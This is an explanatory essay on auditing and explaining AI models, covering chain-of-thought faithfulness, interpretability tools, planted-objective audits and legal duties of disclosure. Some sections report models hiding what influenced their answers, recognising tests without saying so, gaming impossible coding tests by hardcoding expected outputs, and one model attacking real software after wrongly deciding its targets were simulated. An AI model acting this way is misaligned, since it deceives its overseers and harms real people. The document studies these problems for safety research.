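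Decision-makers may also see less than the researchers did, because they may see only a model's final answer. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, if the hint is that a professor favours one answer, the model might look for arguments for that answer, find one, and report it accurately. That reasoning would be incomplete but not false. However, an incomplete account can be as unhelpful as a false one to someone looking for spurious patterns, because it may leave out the pattern that influenced the answer.

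A model's stated reasoning is probably most reliable when the model can't do the task without it, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful. For example, a model may need written steps for a long calculation but not to copy a professor's answer. The paper also cites research showing that models often continue writing long after their answer is effectively fixed, so some later steps may not affect it.

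### Influences from emails and browsing history

A language model that works as an agent also reads emails, notes and web pages, any of which could influence its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 openly released models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put information about the user's views in either the user's message or the result of a software tool, as a plain summary or as raw material such as browsing history.

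When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often with raw material than with summaries. They also appeared less often with tool results than with messages, even when the wording was identical. Answers that matched the user's views without an explicit decision to do so were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with messages.

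Some answers may have matched the information by coincidence, in which case the model had nothing to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not eliminate it, by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the information. If models paid less attention to tool results, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches with those results.

Telling models to name the source of each relevant piece of information did not reliably help. The difference between messages and tool results shrank in seven models but grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because more answers followed information in the user's message without saying so. Having another AI model read the reasoning also helped little. GPT-5.6-Luna detected tailored answers with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, but at most 0.02 of that came from the reasoning rather than the rest of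 the conversation.

The UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported that the model often attacked in the replays even where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated.

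Researchers have also tested whether language models can report their own internal states by inserting a pattern associated with some concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detects anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and judged the results "fairly messy". Much of what looked like self-knowledge could have other explanations. Shiller could not test the leading companies' own models this way. At present, asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor substitute for examining the model itself.

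### Reading internal activity

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An auditor with white-box access can record them, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning because the network uses it to represent many different things.

A sparse autoencoder tries to break the list into more meaningful parts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the list of activations, h, from a few entries in a large dictionary:

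h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the list inaccurately and for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers look for the texts in which a pattern is strongest. If those texts are all about nursing, the researchers might label the pattern "nursing". They call these patterns features, but the patterns are internal to the model, unlike input features such as an applicant's debts.

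Circuit tracing estimates how much each of these internal features contributes to later ones and to the output, and shows the connections as a graph. Researchers check the graph by suppressing a feature and running the model again.

Researchers need to check what each feature does because features with similar labels can have different roles. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model answered "Green" when asked the colour of grass. Two of its active internal features seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was mainly about the numerical codes that software uses for colours. When the model was asked about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

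Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out which of three to five similar-looking internal features had affected an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it averaged 0.45 using the usual descriptions of the features. This improved to 0.36 when it was also told which later features each one connects to. The test had only ten groups of features, but it suggests that even a capable reader can't learn much about a feature's effect from its usual description.

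Newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the original information.

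Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to look for problems in the model. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported this finding. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the sentences are true, so the two copies could in principle use a misleading sentence as a code that only they can interpret.

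Examining a language model's internal features can reveal a spurious pattern in a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers listed the internal features that most affected its answers, and a person picked out those related to gender rather than profession. After the researchers removed those features, the classifier did much better on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated.

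The person could do this without any biographies of female professors or male nurses, much as a radiologist could reject the text tag without data from a second hospital. But the researchers had planted the pattern and knew what they hoped to find. They also used small language models that are now old.

A convincing label can also be meaningless. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without allowing for chance, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI models has a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and have learned nothing. They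 recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a planted fault without knowing what it was. They trained a language model to do whatever it expected automatic scoring systems to reward, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model for concerning behaviour.

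The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. This fits the earlier argument that black-box access is weakest when nobody knows what to look for, but a single unsuccessful team is limited evidence. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams had the training data too. Someone who searches the training data can find the source of a planted behaviour without understanding the network's internal activity.

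### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A human audit is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flattered every user. Others showed their behaviour only in certain situations. For example, some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some criticised proposed laws on AI. The models rarely admitted these behaviours when asked.

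The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the researchers varied its other tools. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tools | Access needed | Success rate |
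|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | black-box | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a second model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with prompts from a second model | black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honest answers | white-box | 22.3% |

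In text completion, the model continues a passage instead of replying to a user, which can reveal information that it withholds in conversation. Without the second model's help, the investigator had to write its own passages and did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of those investigations, it never used the tool.

All the white-box tools did worse overall than the best black-box ones. They helped most on the group of models that was easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

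The white-box tools still provided useful leads in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. The investigator succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed internal features about regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 when using text completion with the second model's help.

In another case, some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The investigator had relevant evidence from the sparse autoencoder, which found internal features about the format of programming problems, but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with choosing the right one from many possibilities.

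AuditBench compares tools for finding part of a model's rule, as used by one fairly small model acting as the investigator. White-box access gave the investigator internal features, descriptions of activations or altered answers, but no account of how the audited model behaved. An investigator told that "this model criticises specific laws on AI" would have had nothing left to discover. The results therefore don't show that knowing a model's rule is of little use. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the same evidence.

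The success rates may also overstate how easily an auditor could find a real fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a specific behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops by itself. Even after a successful investigation, a company would have ten guesses to check without knowing which one was right.

The ranking of the tools may change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with their text descriptions did better than the alternatives on an automated auditing test. The agents could succeed even without the audited model's training data.

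### The shift in priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more practical than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

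Auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop tools that inspect activations directly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on specific safety problems. Both teams still try to understand parts of a model's rule, but neither now treats a complete explanation as its main goal.

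Other researchers are more optimistic about written reasoning or more sceptical of tools that read activations. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can remain very useful for monitoring even if it is not completely faithful. The objection from Méloux and colleagues applies to any tool whose descriptions sound plausible, so monitors that turn activations into sentences would need to pass the same tests. AuditBench gives some support to black-box methods, since its best tools needed only inputs and outputs. But all its main results come from versions of Llama 3.3, which is much older than the models that worry Lindsey, so they don't show whether black-box tools will work as well on models that can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

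## What do law and regulators require decision-makers to know?

Tools for examining a model help only people with access to it, which the company or agency running the model usually controls. Courts have had to decide how much that company or agency must reveal when someone's medical care, job or prison sentence is at stake. Three American rulings from 2016 and 2017 concern systems far simpler than a language model, and at least one of those systems used a secret formula that anyone could have read if it had been disclosed.

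### A secret spreadsheet in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. Each year, an assessor records what help a person needs, and software turns this record into a budget. Around 2012, some people's budgets fell by more than 30 percent. Their lawyer, Eppink, asked the state how it had calculated the new amounts, and the state replied that this was a trade secret. Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee in *AI in Government* that within weeks of the lawsuit, a federal court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

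The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes how the spreadsheet worked. It started with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each recorded fact. For one woman, the calculation began

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

and continued through her other needs. This is the same form as a points score, so secrecy was the obstacle here, not complexity.

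People couldn't tell what was wrong with the formula just by reading it, because a deduction of $3,190.68 for someone's age doesn't look obviously right or wrong. The problems were easier to see in the data behind it. The state started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Many of the rest had ID numbers that matched nobody, or impossible values such as a budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region was substantially underrepresented. The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result, but the judge reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

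State officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money. The state argued in its defence that the average participant spent less than their budget. The judge replied that this could be true while hundreds of people had inadequate budgets. Similarly, a model can have a high average test score and still serve one group badly. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low. When its staff still reviewed disputed budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of them.

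Officials who had the spreadsheet couldn't explain it either. Eppink asked several of them under oath why the new formula had cut some budgets so severely, and each one referred the question to a colleague. Interviewed in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Eppink doubted that the state had even known how bad the formula was. Officials could have found the problems in their own records at any time, but nobody looked until outsiders got access. The outsiders then needed more than $40,000 for three experts and over 2,000 hours of legal work.

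The judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. To address rule-level errors, the state had to produce a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly, and a partial settlement gave participants and the public the right to inspect the method. To address case-level errors, the state had to tell people why their budgets had fallen and let them use the relevant parts of the assessor's booklet in an appeal. An assessor copied scores from that booklet by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

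The plaintiffs won the case, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state had still not introduced a fair new system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

Arkansas had a similar problem with the home-care assessment, described earlier, that recorded no foot problems for an amputee. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the algorithm therefore reduced that person's care and negatively affected nearly half of recipients.

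### Scores that nobody could check

In Houston, secrecy prevented outsiders from finding out whether teachers' ratings were faulty. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

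In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that SAS kept its scoring software secret even from the district, which did not audit the teachers' scores. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than a teacher could and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but said it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could alter other teachers' scores. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to check one.

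The judge distinguished case-level errors, where SAS miscalculated a score by its own method, from rule-level errors, where the method itself failed to measure good teaching. The teachers had a good legal argument about case-level errors but almost none about rule-level ones. The judge found that they had no meaningful way to check their scores and let their due process claim go forward. Their challenge to the method failed because their expert had conceded that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they have some rational connection to a legitimate goal.

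This ruling came before trial, and the two sides then settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them. The teachers never learned whether the scores contained errors.

The third ruling allowed more secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and attempting to flee a traffic officer. The judge ruled out probation, partly because COMPAS, the risk assessment tool described earlier, rated Loomis as high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy made it impossible to check the score's accuracy.

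In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other evidence contradicted the score. This would help a defendant whose file contained the wrong number of arrests, but not one whose correct number had received far too much weight.

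The justices allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required a written warning with each score. The warning must state that the weighting is secret, that nobody has completed a study of the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need regular monitoring and updating. The lack of a Wisconsin study is the most informative point, because it means the tool may not work as well there as it did on the national sample. But none of this helps a judge decide whether a particular defendant's score is too high. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, the warning that worked named the unusual feature of the apartment on the screen.

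### Current duties in Europe and the United States

Legislators and regulators have also created more general duties. Most either entitle a person to an explanation of one decision or require an organisation to examine or document the whole model. The loan rule with the browser condition shows how differently these two kinds of duty work.

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that such a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex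 formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

An applicant who failed only the browser condition could use this right to learn that a different browser would have changed the decision. An applicant refused because of high debts might never hear about the browser, and approved applicants have little reason to ask. The right could therefore expose the spurious pattern, but only if someone refused because of their browser asked and then told someone who could investigate. Applicants could also pool their answers, much as drivers' requests for their own data made an audit of Uber possible.

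In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Under the official commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, so a lender that refused someone because of their web browser would have to tell them. However, the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant would learn that the browser mattered, but not whether there was good evidence for using it. If the model is opaque, the lender also has to work out its reasons with a post hoc explanation, which can leave out part of the model's rule.

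The EU's AI Act includes both kinds of duty for high-risk systems:

- **Article 13** requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances that could affect its performance.
- **Article 14** requires a design that helps human overseers understand the system's limits and notice anomalies, in addition to the power to override it.
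- **Article 86** entitles a person significantly affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 is the most useful of these for finding a spurious pattern, because the information goes to the hospital or lender that is deciding whether to use the model. But a provider can only list the limitations it knows about. The developer of the X-ray model that followed a text tag (rule B) could honestly report 95 percent accuracy without having noticed the tag. Article 14 would help a radiologist who saw the model make an odd mistake, but rule B makes few such mistakes at the first hospital. Article 86 concerns one person and one decision, so it has the same weakness as the right to an explanation under the data protection law.

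All three articles were due to apply from August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, by up to 16 months for uses such as credit scoring. The timetable now in force may therefore differ from the original.

Banking supervision has come closer to requiring knowledge of the rule. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to have models challenged by qualified people who did not build them. These reviewers were to assess whether a model's design made sense, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. Their job would include asking why a browser should predict repayment, but with an opaque model they would first have to discover that the browser mattered. Guidance is also easier to revise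 than a statute, so a bank has to follow the current version.

### Restrict the model or audit it?

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analyse when it would be a mistake for a regulator to ban a complex model it can't understand and require one that people can read. They model a lender that builds a credit score and a regulator whose goals differ from the lender's. For example, the regulator may care more about how loans perform in a recession or about differences between racial groups.

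The regulator can choose between two policies. Under the first, the lender may use only a simple formula with a few features, and the regulator sets the weights. Under the second, the lender may use any model, and the regulator sees the formula with a few features that best imitates the model's predictions. The regulator decides what this simplified account must look like. The lender complies, then sets the part of the model that the account leaves out however it wants.

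Let f_L be the rule the lender would prefer and f_R the one the regulator would prefer. Let s be the features permitted in the simple model, and a the features shown in the audit. The regulator does better by allowing a complex model and auditing it if

min E[(f_L − f_R − a·β)²] < min E[(f_R − s·β)²]

where E is an average over applicants and each side uses the weights β that make it as small as possible. The left-hand side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the audit can't show. The right-hand side is the part of the regulator's own preferred rule that a simple model can't express. In other words, auditing is better when the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal rule.

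One of the paper's examples involves two facts about an applicant, a past default and a line of credit secured on a home. Having the credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. Suppose that half of applicants have defaulted before, 30 percent have the credit line, and the two are unrelated. Both sides agree that a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. The lender wants to add 6 points for the credit line, while the regulator wants to subtract 4. With these invented numbers, the average squared distance from the regulator's preferred prediction is:

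| Policy | Distance from the regulator's preferred rule |
|---|---|
| Simple model using only past defaults | 0.0003 |
| Any model, audit shows the effect of past defaults | 0.0021 |
| Any model, audit shows the effect of the credit line | 0 |

Banning complex models is better than auditing the wrong feature but worse than auditing the right one. A general-purpose explanation tool would probably pick past defaults, the wrong feature, because they account for much more of the variation in the lender's predictions than the right one does. Blattner and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best audit focuses on where the two sides disagree instead of on the features that matter most overall.

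They also tested the policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, using more than 500 variables. An unrestricted lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A simple model reduced this gap by only 1.0 point, to 3.5 points, and predicted repayment considerably less well. A complex model with a general audit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and an audit aimed at group differences reduced it to almost zero.

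These results are a good argument against banning complex models to enforce a known goal. They are much less relevant to finding unknown errors, because the analysis assumes that the regulator knows how the features relate to repayment and which rule it would prefer, and that it receives a truthful summary. It also assumes that the lender may have the wrong goals but doesn't make mistakes. If neither side has noticed that the browser condition is a coincidence, they have no disagreement about it for an audit to target.

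The paper's analysis of hospitals has the same limit. Blattner and colleagues find that a flexible model needs no restriction when a hospital's patients differ from the vendor's only in how common each type of patient is. This finding assumes that patients with the same features are equally likely to be ill in both places. Rule B breaks that assumption because a tag that indicates illness at the first hospital is unrelated to illness at the second. Blattner and colleagues also set aside the difficulty of learning from limited data, which causes overfitting.

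### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations that want to keep a rule secret usually give one of two reasons. The first is gaming, where people change their behaviour to get a result they don't deserve. If the lender published its browser condition, any applicant could install the right browser in a few minutes without becoming more likely to repay. The second is that competitors could copy a published model, which would reduce the incentive to develop one.

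How easily people can game a rule depends on its proxies, the features it uses to stand in for what the organisation wants to know. An applicant who learns that high debts lead to refusal can pay them down, which isn't gaming because it makes the loan safer. But an applicant can satisfy the browser condition without becoming a better borrower, because the browser has so little to do with repayment. A lender that objects to disclosing the condition for this reason is partly admitting that it is a poor proxy. Some good proxies are also easy to game, though. A tax office may have an excellent sign of fraud that fraudsters could easily avoid if they knew about it.

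Trade secrecy can also be a weak excuse. Idaho's staff had written the budget formulas themselves, for a public program with no competitors. The state later chose another company's assessment for its new system, and that company refused to let participants see the manual for assessors. According to Eppink, the company withdrew from Idaho rather than risk having to show them the manual, which it sold on its website for $130. An agency can therefore lose a tool it wants because of disclosure rules, even when there is little secret to protect.

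Secrecy may protect a useful model, but it can also protect an organisation that has saved money on testing or left other people to bear the harm from its mistakes. A regulator can't tell which from the organisation's case for secrecy alone, but the pattern of the model's errors gives some indication. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 30 percent of the people who would have repaid and wrongly approves only 2 percent of those who would default. The lender loses money when borrowers default, while wrongful refusals mostly harm the people refused. A large imbalance like this, or a large difference in error rates between social groups, could create a presumption in favour of more disclosure. The lender could rebut that presumption, for example by showing that one default costs it as much as it earns from many good loans.

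Disclosure can be partial. A lender could publish a description of its training data and main design choices, and show the exact weights only to a regulator. The Idaho judge similarly suggested that a protective order and access to only the relevant pages would address the publisher's concerns about the assessor's booklet. The Houston judge reasoned instead that SAS could keep its secrets if the district stopped basing dismissals on them.

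A regulator can use errors to decide who must disclose more only if someone can measure those errors. A lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the 30 percent in the example would be hard to establish. The approach can also miss a spurious pattern that hasn't caused trouble yet. Rule B's errors at the first hospital are rare and evenly split between sick and healthy patients, so a regulator looking at them would see no reason to ask for the rule.

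## Is a record of reliability a substitute for a known rule?

A regulator that can't see a lender's rule for approving loans can still check how many of the borrowers repaid. If a model's predictions have been right for years and in many places, it may seem unnecessary to know what they are based on. This view is a form of what philosophers call reliabilism, which holds that people can justifiably believe the output of a reliable process without knowing how the process works. If that is correct, decision-makers need good tests and a good record, and rule transparency is at most a convenience.

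### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Randomised trials let people trust a drug before they understand it. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to a new drug and 1,000 to the usual treatment, and 100 patients die on the new drug and 150 on the usual treatment. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, severity of illness and factors nobody has thought of. If the drug made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. The researchers can conclude that the drug saves lives without knowing anything about its chemistry.

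In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge machine learning models by the same standard. As Grote explains in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), London reasons that medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands the causes involved. A hospital could randomly choose which patients' doctors see a model's predictions, then compare how the two groups of patients fare. Grote agrees with London that such tests should measure patients' health, since a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to a better outcome.

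Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Someone who reads a model's rule could similarly be misled by a pattern that merely sounds right.

Reliabilists can also argue that the asthma rule was dangerous because nobody had tested the pneumonia model for deciding whom to send home, though its predictions were sound. The remedy would be to approve a model only for decisions on which it has been tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. But a trial of sending home patients the model rated low-risk would have exposed the problem by endangering the participants with asthma. The doctors who saw the rule recognised the danger without putting anyone at risk.

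### Evidence of reliability

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) develops a general theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. It must tend to give true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", including ones that haven't come up yet, so a good record alone isn't enough.

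Nobody can observe that tendency directly, so Durán describes three types of evidence for it, called reliability indicators. Technical indicators include error rates, validation and a history of successes and failures. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses, did badly on these because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly and its error messages were often cryptic. Scientific indicators concern whether the system incorporates established theories and expert knowledge. Social indicators come from debate among specialists, who try to replicate results and compare them with what they already know.

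Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to search for existing drugs that might help COVID-19 patients. It used known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Another scientist, Favalli, then warned that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted this limitation, and further laboratory tests supported their original conclusion.

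Favalli could criticise the suggestion without knowing how the software had found it, because scientists already understood much about how baricitinib acts in the body. This supports reliabilism, but specialists can't check many outputs separately in this way. If a model estimates one patient's risk of death at 14 percent, a specialist has no mechanism to examine.

Debate can also depend on someone knowing part of the rule. Durán cites the asthma pattern to show that a model can do well on technical and scientific indicators and still fail to meet doctors' needs. But the doctors in that project could object only because a readable model had shown the pattern.

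Durán doesn't consider high accuracy sufficient. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and it achieved an AUC of 0.954. To check for overfitting, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that criminals have distinctive faces. An unnoticed difference in how the photographs were taken could have produced the same results.

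Durán rejects the model because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, which the model ignored. As with the knee X-rays and beer, people can reject the model without knowing its rule. Durán adds that inspecting the network could not have justified its outputs, because that would use the network's own workings as evidence for its conclusions. That seems right, but inspection could still have given people a reason to reject the outputs, for example by showing that the network relied on clothing. Someone looking for errors needs only a reason to reject the outputs.

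### Which cases does the record cover?

Whether a record of reliability can substitute for a known rule depends largely on what counts as an appropriate range of cases. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that computational reliabilism doesn't say how to determine that range. They describe a neural network that accurately imitated part of a climate model but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4°C, beyond anything in its training data. By contrast, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicts the shapes of almost all proteins. One reason is that the library of basic protein structures is essentially complete, so a new protein is seldom very different from those the system learned from.

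Temperature is an easy limit to check because climate scientists know that it matters. Two hospitals can differ in thousands of ways, and a randomised trial doesn't show which differences are important. Random assignment makes the groups within the trial similar, but the trial's hospitals may still differ from others. A trial at the first hospital in the X-ray example could therefore show that rule B helps patients, even though the model would fail at the second. Someone who knows that the model follows a text tag can ask how the second hospital uses tags.

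Grote makes a similar objection to London's comparison with drugs. Researchers often assume that a drug's effects will carry over to ordinary care if the trial included all the relevant groups, although philosophers dispute how far this holds. But a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. This is good evidence that test results may not transfer, but weaker evidence that users need to know the rule. The staff could see that the system was failing to grade images, and a short local trial would probably have revealed the problem.

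Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only in some places. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors. Some of this disagreement may reflect national differences in treatment rather than mistakes.

A reliabilist can reply that each hospital should test the model on its own patients, keep monitoring it and rely on experienced staff to notice anything odd. This works well for large failures. If a model's accuracy has fallen from 95 to 50 percent, 20 confirmed cases will nearly always show that something is wrong. A failure that affects one patient in 50 is harder to detect this way, because a local test of 200 patients would include only about four affected patients.

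Monitoring also takes time. Suppose a hospital uses rule B on 20 X-rays a day, then changes its procedures so that tags no longer indicate who is ill. The model's accuracy falls to 50 percent. If doctors confirm each diagnosis two weeks later, the model will make about 140 mistakes before the first confirmed results arrive. A manager who knew the rule could have stopped using the model on the day the procedures changed.

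Reliabilism is therefore most convincing when tests can cover nearly all the cases a model will encounter, or when mistakes are harmless and people notice them quickly. Wide testing is also better than reading the rule for checking whether a strange pattern is real. Knowing the rule is more useful when conditions are about to change or outcomes take years to appear, because it lets people anticipate failures that the record doesn't yet show.

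### When opacity gets in the way

For Grote, opacity is a problem only when it prevents people from achieving a particular purpose. In medicine, the two main purposes at risk are making sure that models work on new patients and helping clinicians make good decisions with them.

For the first purpose, Grote cites models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays by using text markers, image edges and the position of patients' shoulders. Without knowing the rule, developers might avoid such shortcuts by training on more varied images or removing misleading features. Grote doubts that either method would be enough alone, because medical datasets are often small, privacy rules limit sharing and there are too many possible shortcuts to remove.

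For the second purpose, the difficulty comes when the clinician and the model disagree. Suppose each is right about 90 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so their records don't help. If the model is instead right 99 percent of the time, it is right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. A clinician who knows only these figures should always defer to the model, including in the one disagreement in 12 where the clinician is right. Grote criticises London's approach for leaving clinicians in this position. To recognise when the model is wrong, they would need to know something about what it had considered, such as whether it had taken account of a symptom they thought decisive.

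*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and models. The experiments described earlier give this claim only limited support, because adding an explanation to a prediction often brought no significant improvement. Grote prefers to build readable parts into a neural network, as in one model that examines mammograms by imitating how radiologists compare cases.

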